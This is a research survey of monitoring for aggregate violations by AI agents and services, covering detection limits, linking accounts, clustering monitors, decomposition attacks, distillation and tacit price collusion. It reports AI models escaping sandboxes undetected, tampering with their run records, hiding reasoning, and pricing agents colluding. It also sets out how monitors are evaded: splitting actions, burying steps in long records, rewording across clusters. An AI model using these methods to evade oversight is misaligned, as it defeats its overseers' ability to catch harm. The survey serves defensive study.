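The 77% figure, which the paper calls accuracy, is recall, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Tian and colleagues give no false-positive rate. They could have measured one by running the monitors on the harmless versions of the tasks, which they had made to check why one agent refused the originals. Many of the tasks include one plainly harmful action, such as switching off the firewall. Aggregate violations have no such action, so monitors may catch a smaller share of them.

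### Weaker evidence from newer models

Recent models may be harder to monitor. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, describes monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell from the available evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) warns that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

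One of these properties is that models need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the findings, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for the previous best. Newer models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. Written reasoning may therefore become less useful to monitors than it was in CUAHarm.

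AISI also had models try to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can reach, while a monitor examined only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The rate was 32% for a newer model that AISI identified only as DERWENT. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all its runs. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off.

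The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. That is mildly encouraging for aggregate monitoring, since a longer plan leaves more evidence. But escaping a sandbox is forbidden in itself, and complex technical steps towards it tend to look odd. An agent that splits a purchase into ten orders instead of three may leave a longer record in which no part looks odd.

AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. 凤凰网科技 also reports that OpenAI found its agents had tried to tamper with the records of their own runs. A company should therefore keep the record where the agent cannot edit it.

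### Missing things in long records

A monitor given every action can still miss the important ones. *Classifier Context Rot* (Martin and Roger, May 2026) tested this on coding agents' records, which often exceed 500,000 tokens. Earlier tests of monitors rarely used records of more than 100,000 tokens.

In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 reviewed records of runs in which an agent disabled a firewall. When 800,000 tokens of ordinary coding work came before these runs, the models missed the dangerous actions between 2 and 30 times as often as in the original short records. Detection was worst when the action came in the middle of the record. With 500,000 harmless tokens before the attack and 100,000 after it, one model that was not using extended reasoning detected only 5% of attacks.

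More reasoning usually helped the monitor detect attacks. Running it at several points during the work usually helped too, because each dangerous action was then near the end of what the monitor had read. Reminders after every tool call to look for harmful actions helped it detect obvious attacks, but not the firewall attacks when long stretches of harmless work surrounded them.

Martin and Roger also trained GPT-4.1 on an artificial task much like the purchasing problem, in which the model checked a log of company spending against a policy on whose transactions needed approval. The training slightly improved its detection of obvious attacks but worsened its detection of the firewall attacks, so it did not make the model a better general monitor.

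In all these tests, the attack took up a short part of the record. Martin and Roger suspect that an attack spread over the whole record would be even harder to detect. Checking at several points would also help less, because only some of the relevant steps would be recent at each check.

Length may not be the only cause of these failures. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) compared records of equal length filled either with neutral text or with statements that looked like the evidence the model had to find. Most of the increase in error came from statements that gave a different value for the same item. A single such statement multiplied the model's error score by 9 to 110. These records had at most 32,000 tokens, so the result may not explain failures at 800,000. But it suggests that three related orders would be harder to find among hundreds of similar orders than among the same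 amount of unrelated text.

Models also differ greatly in how well they handle long records. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on sessions of 2 to 64 turns. Given the relevant rule and a pair of sessions to compare, two of the monitors were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones. Their short-session results did not predict this drop, so a company needs to test its monitor on records as long as those its agents produce.

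### What each method costs and loses

If a monitor rereads the entire record after each new action, the total amount it reads grows roughly with the square of the record's length. Suppose the purchasing agent has 300 sessions of 20,000 tokens each in 30 days, and the company checks the record after every session. The table compares the amount of reading needed if each summary or selected excerpt has 300 tokens.

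| What the monitor reads after each session | Total tokens read | What it tends to lose |
|---|---|---|
| The whole record so far | 903 million | Actions in the middle, or among many similar ones |
| The new session, then all the summaries | 19.5 million | Details that seemed unimportant when the model wrote the summary |
| The new session, then the 30 most suspicious excerpts | 8.6 million | Steps that look innocent alone |

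Checking the whole record once a day would reduce the number of tokens read over the month to 93 million, but an alarm could come a day late. By the end of the month, the record would contain 6 million tokens, which is too much for many models to read at once.

Summaries are not always cheaper than the full history. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) found that summaries saved money on long conversations, but on short ones they used an average of 1,830 tokens, compared with 861 for the full history, because writing and updating a summary has a fixed overhead. The summary-based system was also more accurate than a classifier that read the full transcript in both datasets tested.

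*SUMONE* (2026) compares agents working from summaries of their own history with agents given the full history. On research tasks, summaries lowered the F1 score from 0.52 to 0.48 and cut the cost by 78%. On programming tasks, they lowered the share of tasks solved from 63% to 59% and cut the cost by 42%. A monitor could lose more by relying on summaries, because a working agent's summariser can at least use the task to judge which details matter.

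Selecting requests by suspicion score has the most serious weakness for detecting aggregate violations. An agent that carefully splits up a forbidden action makes each request seem innocent enough to be discarded. If the purchasing agent's $9,400 order gets the same score as hundreds of ordinary orders, the model may never receive all three orders together. The company could instead select by relevance, so that when a new order arrives, the monitor retrieves earlier orders for compatible parts, however harmless each one looked.

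A program can also turn the record into an organised view before any model reads it. *Parsing the Stream* (2026) tested this on 12 transcripts of long agent runs, with a median length of about 6 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 5 answered 86% of questions correctly with the organised view and 51% with the raw text, and the view made reading five to seven times cheaper. The difference was largest for questions that required adding something up over the whole run. On one such question, about files, accuracy was 13% to 20% with the raw text and nearly 100% with the view. The test covered factual questions rather than judgements about violations, but aggregate monitors depend on the same ability to add things up over a run.

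### Judging the spirit of a mandate

The case for using a language model is strongest when the written rules don't fully capture their purpose. A $10,000 approval limit, for example, exists so that a manager reviews large purchases. A model that understands this could allow three departments' separate printer orders but flag three orders for parts of one system, even if the written rule treats both cases the same. This is only useful if the model judges similar cases similarly.

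CUAHarm includes a case in which more evidence made a monitor's judgment worse. An agent installed a program that puts a heavy load on the processor, ran it, and shut the computer down. The monitor labeled these actions malicious when it was given nothing else. When it was also given the agent's reasoning and the instruction to overheat the processor, it labeled the same actions a legitimate stress test, although the extra evidence should have made the harm clearer.

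Verdicts also change with the model. Judging from actions alone, Claude 3.7 Sonnet caught an average of 58% of CUAHarm's computer tasks and its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet, caught 68%, so the two must have reached different verdicts on at least about a tenth of the tasks. A company that upgrades its monitoring model therefore changes what it enforces, even if nobody edits the mandate.

Language models seem to agree with human reviewers more often when the violations are precisely described. AuthorizationBench's scoring model, which had a list of the forbidden actions, nearly always agreed with a human reviewer, while an expert rejected more than a quarter of the violations that ScopeBench's model had flagged. ScopeBench's experts also often disagreed with each other, so some of the model's apparent errors may reflect an unclear mandate.

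Neither comparison looked separately at cases in which permitted actions broke a mandate only in combination, so agreement on those cases could be lower. A company can measure that agreement by having two people judge a sample of complete records before they learn the monitor's verdict. Anthropic's reviewers, by contrast, started from the model's report on the user, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. The company should also run the monitor several times on the same record, and on versions that differ only in irrelevant details such as the employee's name or the wording of a request. If the verdict changes, the monitor is not applying the mandate consistently.

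Dividing the work can also make the model's judgement easier to check. In the purchasing example, a program can add up the orders exactly, and the model only has to decide whether the three parts are for the same system. This question is much narrower than whether the agent followed the intent of its mandate, and a reviewer can check the answer against a parts catalogue.

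## Linking activity across sessions, accounts and agents

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a cyber-espionage campaign against about 30 organisations and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group's software divided each attack into small technical tasks for separate instances of Claude. Each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The operators also claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences.

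Anthropic says it detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At the attack's peak, the group made thousands of requests, at several operations per second, far faster than a person can work. In the ten days after detection, investigators mapped the operation and banned accounts as they identified them. Brown and colleagues describe this as stitching together evidence from separate sessions. Anthropic did not publish which evidence connected the sessions. Its investigation confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, so the detection came too late for some victims.

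Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that this method has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals.

An aggregate monitor must link actions before it can add them up. Linkage is evidence that actions in different sessions, accounts or agents belong to one actor or one plan.

### What each signal is worth

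The simplest way for a monitor to link activity is to group everything that happens under one account, but one person may open many accounts, and several people may use the same one. In a case from the September 2026 report, attackers stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A monitor that grouped actions by account would have mixed the attackers' requests with the company's.

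Payment and network data can connect different accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI developers of secretly collecting Claude's answers to train their own models, through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged roughly 670 exchanges, which might not look unusual for a programmer. The accounts that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. Moonshot, another of the three developers, used several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognise as one operation.

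Resellers make these signals less reliable. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. A shared network address could then link two people whose only connection was the reseller.

Unrelated accounts are more likely to share timing and content by chance. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, but many honest customers also try a new model on its first day. Thousands of people may also copy the same popular prompt. The combination stood out because tens of thousands of variations of a prompt came from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

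The strength of each of these signals depends on how many unrelated accounts share it. The table shows this for two $9,300 orders that arrive from different accounts at the purchasing company.

| Signal | Strong evidence of one plan | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Account | One employee created both accounts | Both accounts belong to the same department |
| Payment | Both use a card issued to one person | Both use the company's general account |
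| Network | Both requests come from one laptop | Both come from the office network |
| Shared file or supplier | Both cite the same supplier's quote | Both use the company's largest supplier |
| Timing | The second order repeatedly follows within seconds of the first | Both arrive on Monday morning |
| Content | The two parts fit only each other | Both orders are for computer parts |

Anthropic gives no error rates for its signals, but a calculation with invented numbers shows why a large service usually needs more than one signal to link accounts. Suppose a service has a million accounts and one operator controls 100 of them. There are about 500 billion pairs of accounts, and both accounts belong to the operator in only 4,950 of them. Suppose also that two of the operator's accounts share a payment card 30% of the time, while two unrelated accounts do so once in 10 million. A monitor that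 links accounts whenever they share a card would find about 1,485 true pairs and 50,000 false ones, so only about 3% of its links would be correct.

The monitor could also require a shared network address. If 40% of the operator's account pairs share an address and one in 10,000 unrelated pairs does, about 594 true pairs and 5 false ones would remain. This assumes the two signals are independent. In practice, families and small firms often share both a card and a network, so many more innocent pairs would remain.

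The monitor can also chain its links. If account A shares a card and address with B, and B shares another card and address with C, the monitor can group all three. The 594 pairs could then connect most of the operator's 100 accounts. But chaining spreads errors, because one false link could add a whole office's innocent accounts to the group.

A company that runs 20 agents has only 190 pairs to consider, so it can rely on much weaker signals than a public service can.

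### Clustering conversations by meaning

A monitor can also start from content and look for groups of similar conversations, whichever accounts they came from. Anthropic built a system for this, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe. Clio analyses a large sample of past conversations in one batch, so a company can run it periodically but not use it to check each request as it arrives. It works as follows:

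1. A model extracts features of each conversation, such as its topic or the task the user wanted done.
2. Another model converts one of these descriptions into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
3. A standard algorithm called k-means divides the embeddings into groups, each around an average point.
4. A model names and summarises each group, and the system arranges the groups from broad categories to narrow ones.

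In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio recovered the original categories with 94% accuracy. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were coordinated, and removed them. This case is stronger evidence than most of the laboratory tests because it is a confirmed aggregate violation from real use, but it doesn't show how many such networks Clio missed.

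For ordinary research, Clio discards groups of conversations that come from only a few accounts, to protect privacy. Tamkin and colleagues switch off that filter for safety investigations, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Anthropic does not act automatically based on a group alone, because similar conversations may be innocent.

Clio is poorly suited to finding rare plans because it needs a pattern that recurs across many conversations. It could find a network that sends thousands of similar requests but would probably miss a single purchase split into three orders. It also can't connect requests that a user sends to different companies' models.

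### Clustering requests as they arrive

Brown and colleagues designed a monitor that groups requests while an attack is still under way. It processes each new request in five steps:

1. **Score:** A standard monitor reads the request and its conversation so far, and rates them from 0 to 1 for suspicion.
2. **Embed:** A model converts the same text into an embedding.
3. **Assign:** The monitor compares the embedding with the centre of each existing cluster. It adds the request to the closest cluster and adjusts that cluster's centre, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough.
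4. **Store:** The cluster keeps its suspicious contexts in order of score, after removing duplicates.
5. **Review:** If enough evidence has built up, a language model reads the new request with the cluster's most suspicious contexts, and decides whether to allow or refuse it.

Comparing a request with cluster centres is much faster than comparing it with every earlier conversation. Regrouping all conversations after each request would be slower still, because the work grows with the square of the number of conversations.

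A request goes to review if its own score is high but not high enough for immediate refusal. It can also go to review because of its cluster, if the cluster's highest scores add up to more than a threshold and several contexts exceed a minimum. Suppose the monitor adds the top three scores and the threshold is 1.2. Three requests from three accounts, each scoring 0.45, would total 1.35 and trigger a review, although none would do so alone. If each scored 0.05, the total would be only 0.15, too low for a review. The method therefore depends on each part of a plan looking at least slightly suspicious.

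The reviewing model receives a session label with each context and is instructed to treat similar evidence from several sessions as stronger than repetition within one. That makes sense because a user may repeat a request in one conversation just to correct a mistake, which wouldn't explain the same unusual step appearing in several supposedly unrelated sessions.

The researchers spread simulated cyberattacks over many accounts and hid them among 10 or 100 times as many innocent conversations. The table compares their monitor with the standard one. The last two rows come from a separate setting that allows more false alarms in order to catch more attacks.

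| Innocent traffic | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Innocent conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 times | Clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 times | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 times, higher recall | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 times, higher recall | Clustering | 85.0% | 4.30% |

If there were 100 innocent conversations for every harmful one, a stream with 272 harmful conversations would contain 27,200 innocent ones. At the higher-recall setting, the clustering monitor would refuse about 1,170 of the innocent conversations, and the standard monitor about 2,450. Halving wrong refusals is a real gain, but 1,170 is still far too many for a service whose traffic is mostly innocent. Harmful conversations are also likely to be much rarer than this in real traffic.

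The clustering monitor also caught attacks earlier. At the same setting, its 99th-percentile detection time was 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for a standard monitor that caught 68.3% of campaigns. Missed campaigns count at their full length, so part of this improvement comes from catching more campaigns. Only about 1% of requests went to the slower review, so the others took almost no longer than with the standard monitor.

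The innocent traffic was mostly ordinary programming and web tasks. Honest security testers would be harder to tell apart from attackers, and according to the reviewing model's instructions, the test's strict policy can block legitimate defensive work. The monitor also does not establish that two accounts belong to one person, so students on the same security course could be grouped into one cluster, where each student's exercises would make the others look more suspicious.

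Six testers then spent two months trying to defeat the monitor, with full access to its scores and clusters. They found that describing related tasks in different words could spread an attack over neighbouring clusters and delay the review. In response, the researchers made the monitor check several related clusters instead of one.

The testers also found that the monitor caught ordinary jailbreaks, although it was not designed to, because people attempting them tend to reuse variations of one prompt in new sessions and accounts. The monitor flagged requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, whereas within a single conversation the flagging rate rose early and then levelled off. Brown and colleagues take this as evidence that activity across sessions is especially informative. That may be true, but the reviewing model was instructed to give such activity more weight,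 so the result partly reflects the design.

### Joining the logs of one company's agents

A company that runs its own agents knows who operates them, but still has to work out which of their actions belong together. The most direct way is to group log entries from all the agents by the object each action affects, such as a file, a customer, a supplier or a budget. In the *EAIR* experiment, for example, several agents together exceeded a quarterly payment cap. A monitor that grouped payments by the budget they came from would have calculated the correct total, whichever agent paid.

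Files need more care because information can move from one to another. Suppose a finance agent may read salaries but not email outsiders, while a support agent may email outsiders but not read salaries. Their combined log contains these entries:

| Time | Agent | Action | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:05 | Finance | Read | Salary file |
| 9:20 | Finance | Write | Meeting notes |
| 9:40 | Support | Read | Meeting notes |
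| 9:45 | Support | Email to an outsider | Meeting notes attached |

The monitor starts from the email, looks up the attached notes and finds that the finance agent wrote them. It then checks what the finance agent had read before 9:20 and finds the salary file. Neither agent's log contains this whole path. The path shows only that salary data could have reached the outsider, since the notes might not contain any. The monitor still has to compare the notes with the salary file, or hold the email and ask someone to check.

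The order of events matters, because the data could not have travelled this way if the finance agent had read the salary file at 9:30, after writing the notes. The monitor should also ignore objects that nearly every agent uses, such as the staff calendar, because linking actions through them would put the whole company's work into one group. Each object needs a permanent identifier so that renaming the meeting notes does not break the link. A digital fingerprint of a file's contents can identify an exact copy, but not a paraphrase.

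Public buyers have a similar problem with bid rigging, in which suppliers secretly agree who will win a contract and the others submit bids designed to lose. According to *Rigged bids, real costs* (2026), a paper by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, a team that assesses one contract may have no reason to connect the bids. The pattern may appear only when investigators compare bids across contracts, buyers and years.

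The UK publishes data on winning bids but does not collect losing bids centrally, although the CMA considers them critical for detecting bid-rigging. For agents, the equivalent of a losing bid is an action that someone refused or the agent abandoned. If the purchasing company logged only completed orders, its monitor would have no record of the manager refusing the $28,000 purchase.

### When nobody coordinates

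Separate choices sometimes add up to a harmful outcome even though no actor or plan connects them. For example, pricing agents can each decide not to undercut their rivals, and customers then pay more than they would in a competitive market. When sellers keep prices high in this way without communicating, economists call it tacit collusion.

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) simulated markets in which four language model agents each set the price of one product for 200 rounds. Each agent's instructions were to maximise its long-run profit. The agents could not send messages, but each received all four agents' prices from the last 20 rounds. Each product cost 1.00 to make. The competitive price, at which no agent could gain by changing only its own price, was 1.33. The price that maximised the agents' joint profit was 2.05.

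High prices are hard to sustain in this market. If all four sellers charge 2.05, each earns 0.20 per round. If one seller cuts its price to 1.50, it earns 0.34 and the other three earn 0.08 each.

Lee ran each combination of models 20 times and measured the final 50 rounds. In the table, 0% means the sellers earned only the competitive profit and 100% means they earned as much as a monopoly would.

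| Sellers | Share of the extra monopoly profit | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini and two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

The GPT sellers made low profits because their prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying. A monitor that tracked only profits would have misclassified this as strong competition.

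Mixing all four models brought average profits close to the competitive level, but three of the 20 mixed markets still came close to monopoly profits. The difference between the fully mixed markets and the average of the single-model ones was also no longer statistically significant after Lee corrected for testing seven combinations. Markets with two Gemini and two Claude sellers earned higher average profits than markets of either model alone. Their average price was lower than in the all-Gemini markets because four of the all-Gemini markets had stuck at 3.00, which is too high to maximise profit.

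All four models were their providers' cheapest versions and used little or no reasoning, so stronger models may behave differently. Field evidence is scarce because companies have only recently begun to use language models for pricing, as *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out.

The agents' notes were a poor guide to what happened in the markets. Collusion came up in DeepSeek's notes in 34% of rounds, the highest rate of any model, although its markets were fairly competitive. It came up in GPT's notes in 0.1% of rounds, while GPT's prices rose above the monopoly level.

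Inspecting the models and their instructions may not be enough. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that how a company deploys an agent also affects prices. Agents that set a price every round, using raw histories that included rivals' prices, could keep prices high against copies of themselves. Agents that used summaries of their own profits and chose a range of prices for many rounds at a time moved towards competitive prices.

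### Screening a whole market

Shared payment cards and files can't reveal tacit collusion, since the sellers may have no connection beyond competing for the same customers. A monitor has to group actions by market instead. Competition authorities already do this with screens, which are statistical tests for signs of collusion. The OECD's *Data screening tools in competition investigations* (2022) distinguishes structural screens, which identify markets where collusion would be easy, from behavioural screens, which test firms' behaviour for signs of it. A structural screen would flag a market with few sellers and near-identical products. The signs that behavioural screens test for include prices that hardly vary or don't respond to costs, and market shares that stay the same for years.

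In Lee's markets, a screen for stable prices would have correctly flagged the Claude markets, where prices soon settled at a high level. But it would also have wrongly flagged many DeepSeek markets that settled near the competitive price, and missed the GPT markets, where prices never settled. Comparing prices with costs would have distinguished these cases better, but authorities often don't know a seller's costs.

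Authorities use screens mostly on public contracts, where they can get bid records. Brazil's system, Cérebro, searches for suppliers who take turns winning, and for shared wording and file data in bids that are supposed to be independent. In 2018, its results led Brazil's competition authority to investigate 14 companies in connection with more than 500 public tenders. Spain, Portugal and Korea also have screening systems, and the UK is testing one with several government departments.

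Screens can also flag more cases than anyone can investigate. Korea's system once gave so many contracts high scores that officials struggled to choose among them. The CMA cites a study that applied a model trained on 73 proven cartels to about 3.3 million European contracts and found patterns associated with collusion in around a third of them. This could mean that bid rigging is extremely common, that the model raises many false alarms, or both.

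The OECD therefore treats a screen mainly as a reason to start an investigation or a way to decide which case to examine first. Prices that move together may come from an illegal agreement, tacit collusion or coincidence. Tacit collusion is legal in most jurisdictions, so an investigator who finds pricing agents keeping prices high may have no violation to pursue. A company that doesn't want its agent to help keep prices high has to say so in the agent's mandate, for example by requiring approval for any price more than a set percentage above cost.

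## What a monitor cannot learn from requests alone

Payment cards, network addresses and shared files can link the accounts behind one plan. When a service finds no such link, it has only the requests to examine. In 2026, researchers proved two limits on what a monitor can do with requests alone. A better classifier would not remove these limits, because neither depends on how well the monitor understands a request.

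### Identical requests, different outcomes

Suppose a harmful program needs three pieces of code, each of which has ordinary uses. A public AI service receives requests for them from three accounts that it cannot link. The accounts may belong to three unrelated programmers who each need one piece, or to one person who puts the program together on a private computer.

The service's records are the same in both cases, down to the wording and order of the requests, so any rule based only on those records will produce the same decisions in both. Allowing all three requests may permit an attack, while refusing one may block an innocent programmer.

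Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, proved that a monitor cannot distinguish two cases that differ only in who ends up with the answers, because the service has no record of that. This is true even of an ideal monitor, which remembers every request, has unlimited computing power and knows exactly what each answer would enable someone to do. Inspecting a draft answer before release doesn't help, and neither does computing a summary or a suspicion score, because the results would be the same in both cases.

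### The cost to innocent users

The monitor can still prevent the attack by withholding one necessary piece. But if it can't tell which request for that piece comes from the attacker, it has to refuse them all. Withholding the piece that the fewest innocent people want therefore disrupts legitimate use the least.

Suppose that in a typical week 10 innocent people ask for A, 50 for B and 200 for C. Stopping every attack then costs 10 wrong refusals a week. A service that will accept only one a week on average could refuse all requests for A in a randomly chosen tenth of weeks, and the attack would succeed 90% of the time. Sun and colleagues proved that no monitor can do better than this against an attacker who makes one attempt:

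`lowest attack success = 1 − (wrong refusals allowed ÷ wrong refusals needed to stop every attack)`

The formula assumes that nothing about the accounts distinguishes the attacker from the innocent users. Whether that holds depends mostly on how the innocent requests are grouped. If the 10 people who want A are regular customers who ask for it every week, the monitor can serve them and refuse newcomers, but if they are mostly newcomers too, being new doesn't help identify the attacker.

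To stop every single-attempt attack in one collection of requests, the ideal monitor had to refuse about 0.8% of the innocent requests for the same pieces when these came from stable, recognisable groups, and 17.5% when each innocent task came from a new group. The researchers also tried 800 randomly generated groupings between these extremes, with wrong refusals capped at 1%. The median attack success rate was 80%, but most groupings gave rates between 36% and 91%. A service therefore has to study its ordinary customers as well as attacks to learn how well it could protect itself.

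Even the best grouping gives weak protection if an attacker can try again after a refusal. Under the 1% cap, the attacker's lowest possible success rate rises from zero with one attempt to 37% with two and 92% with sixteen. Part of this increase arises because an innocent user refused sixteen times counts as sixteen wrong refusals, so the same cap covers fewer users. If each such user counts once, the theoretical limit doesn't change with the number of attempts.

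### Ten policies, 91 tasks

Sun and colleagues also tested working monitors. They built 91 programming tasks that AI models refused when given the whole task, though an AI service would supply the pieces separately. The tasks needed 365 pieces, and they assembled 11,393 innocent requests for the same pieces and many unrelated requests. A policy counted as usable only if it refused at most 1% of the matching innocent requests and 0.5% of the unrelated ones.

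The study compared ten policies: no monitor, eight realistic monitors, and one monitor that had an exact list of which request supplied which piece. The table shows results for the 21 of 91 tasks that were not used for training or calibration, when the attacker made one attempt. The last row is a theoretical reference, not one of the ten policies.

| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Matching innocent requests refused |
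|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 100% | 0% |
| Best realistic monitor within both caps | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Realistic monitor that stopped the most attacks | 93.9% | 1.4% |
| Exact list, with one record for all accounts | 0% | 22.3% |
| Knowledge of who combines the answers | 0% | 0% |

None of the ten policies gave useful protection within the caps. The policy with the exact list interpreted every request correctly, but it could stop the attacks only by refusing more than a fifth of the innocent requests. When it kept a separate record for each set of linked accounts, it refused no requests and so stopped no attacks. Knowing where the answers went would have solved the problem completely.

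On 23 further tasks, from families new to every monitor, attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time against every policy within the caps when there were about twelve innocent requests for each attack request. When there was only one innocent request per attack request, a monitor that kept a running summary held attack success to 40% for a single attempt and 84% for five. This fits the theory, since withholding a piece that few innocent people want affects few of them.

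One of the eight monitors, adapted from Brown and colleagues' clustering monitor, refused nothing at its chosen threshold. This doesn't contradict their better results, because they tested campaigns whose steps tended to look slightly suspicious, while every step here was something that innocent people also requested. The adaptation also used a small language model with about 2 billion parameters, as did three other monitors. Larger models would probably come closer to the theoretical limit, but they couldn't exceed it.

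The 1% cap is debatable. In one of the test's traffic mixes, only 0.061% of innocent requests were for the same pieces as an attack. The policy with the exact list would have stopped every attack while refusing about one in 6,500 innocent requests overall. The researchers reject this overall rate as a measure because adding unrelated traffic lowers it without reducing the number of innocent requests refused. They are right for most harms, since the people affected, such as programmers who defend networks, would have about a quarter of their requests refused. A service trying to prevent a catastrophe might reasonably accept that, but it would still need a list of dangerous combinations and a reliable way to recognise their parts. Real services have neither in full.

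### The most coordinated innocent group

A monitor can also search for groups of accounts that send unusually similar requests. Khilar studied how well this detects distillation, which means training one AI model on another's answers. Developers often distil their own models, but a competitor can use the technique to copy a model without permission, and may spread the requests over many accounts.

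Ordinary users coordinate too. A homework deadline sends hundreds of students to the same problems, and a company may run the same test questions from several accounts. To avoid constant false alarms, the monitor's threshold has to be above the score that the most coordinated innocent group usually gets each week. A campaign is therefore visible only if it stands out more than that group. Khilar calls this threshold the benign-coordination barrier. It can be measured from innocent traffic, even if the service has never caught a campaign.

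Detection is most limited when an innocent group behaves exactly as a campaign would. Let π be the share of weeks without a campaign that contain such a group, and α the share of weeks without a campaign in which the service accepts a false alarm. The monitor's power (its chance of detecting a campaign in a given week) is at most α/π.

For example, suppose such a group appears in half of innocent weeks and the service accepts false alarms in 1% of innocent weeks. In 100 innocent weeks, 50 contain the group, but the monitor may raise only one false alarm on average. Even if it raises false alarms only in weeks that contain the group, it can flag just 2% of those weeks. A week with a campaign looks the same, so the monitor catches at most 2% of campaigns. If the group appeared in 5% of innocent weeks, the limit would be 20%. At 1% or less, the monitor could flag every week that contains the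 group.

An exact match is a strong assumption. If a campaign differs even slightly from the innocent group, evidence can build up from week to week, so imitation only delays detection. Imitation also limits what a campaign can collect. In the chat records that Khilar used, about 1.5% of ordinary requests were on the mathematical topics a copier would want. A campaign that sent 1,640 requests a week for twelve weeks in the same proportions would include about 290 useful requests. It could add only about 51 more useful requests before an ideal monitor, given the accounts to watch, had enough evidence for an alarm.

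### What the monitor caught

Khilar built such a monitor and tested it on real ChatGPT conversations, treating each internet address as an account. The simulated campaigns used 50 accounts, each about as active as an ordinary user's. Khilar developed the method on earlier data, then ran it once, without further changes, on data from 17 later weeks.

The three main detectors caught 86%, 97% and 100% of simple campaigns, which sent questions from a mathematics dataset. Their false-alarm rates were just under 2%, about twice what their thresholds were set to allow. Examining accounts together was a clear improvement over scoring each account separately, which had caught almost none of these campaigns on the earlier data. When campaigns also contained many ordinary requests, one detector caught 50% to 57% of them and the other two caught none.

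These results come from small populations in which the campaign controlled at least 14% of the accounts. On a service with 100,000 accounts, a campaign with 50 accounts would control 0.05%. When campaigns controlled 2.5% of accounts or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught them and kept false alarms near the intended rate.

This failure occurred because the detector picked other accounts to score. When Khilar scored the campaign's accounts as a group, they exceeded the threshold even at 0.5% of a population of 10,000. A different way of choosing groups found at least 93% of simple campaigns in populations of up to 10,000, but only with thresholds set using the test data. With thresholds set in advance, its false-alarm rate was 5% or higher. Detection at realistic shares is therefore difficult partly because the right groups are hard to find. Better methods might solve that problem,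 but none can avoid the α/π bound.

An alarm also doesn't prove that anyone is copying a model. One detector raised an alarm 87% to 88% of the time when 3 or 10 innocent accounts worked through a standard set of mathematics problems, as a customer comparing AI models might. It caught real copying campaigns about as often, 86% of the time. A service that banned accounts on this evidence would also ban some innocent customers.

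The barrier also changes over time. By Khilar's measure, ordinary users were 1.14 times as coordinated as chance would produce in the earlier period and 2.22 times in the later one. A service therefore has to keep measuring ordinary coordination, but data from recent weeks can mislead it if a campaign was already growing then. In that situation, the most robust detector's success rate fell from 98% to 32%.

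A campaign that escapes detection may still gain little. Khilar trained a small model on the answers each campaign would have collected. Campaigns that escaped every detector raised the model's score on a mathematics test by at most 4.4 percentage points, while a campaign that the detectors caught raised it by 10.4. But this was only one model, which initially lacked the skill, and 4.4 points is about 18 problems out of 400. Models that already had the skill gained about as much from inconspicuous campaigns as from obvious ones.

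### Model copying in 2026

Anthropic reported in February 2026 that roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts had made over 13 million exchanges for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. It published an approximation of one prompt, which thousands of honest users could also have written. The prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give insights based on real data with complete reasoning.

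Anthropic traced the campaigns using network addresses, request metadata and the infrastructure behind them, as well as the requests themselves. In some cases, other companies had observed the same actors. Anthropic also compared the timing of one campaign with MiniMax's public product plans. The case is therefore good evidence that related accounts can be linked, but it doesn't show that a service could have identified the campaigns from the requests alone.

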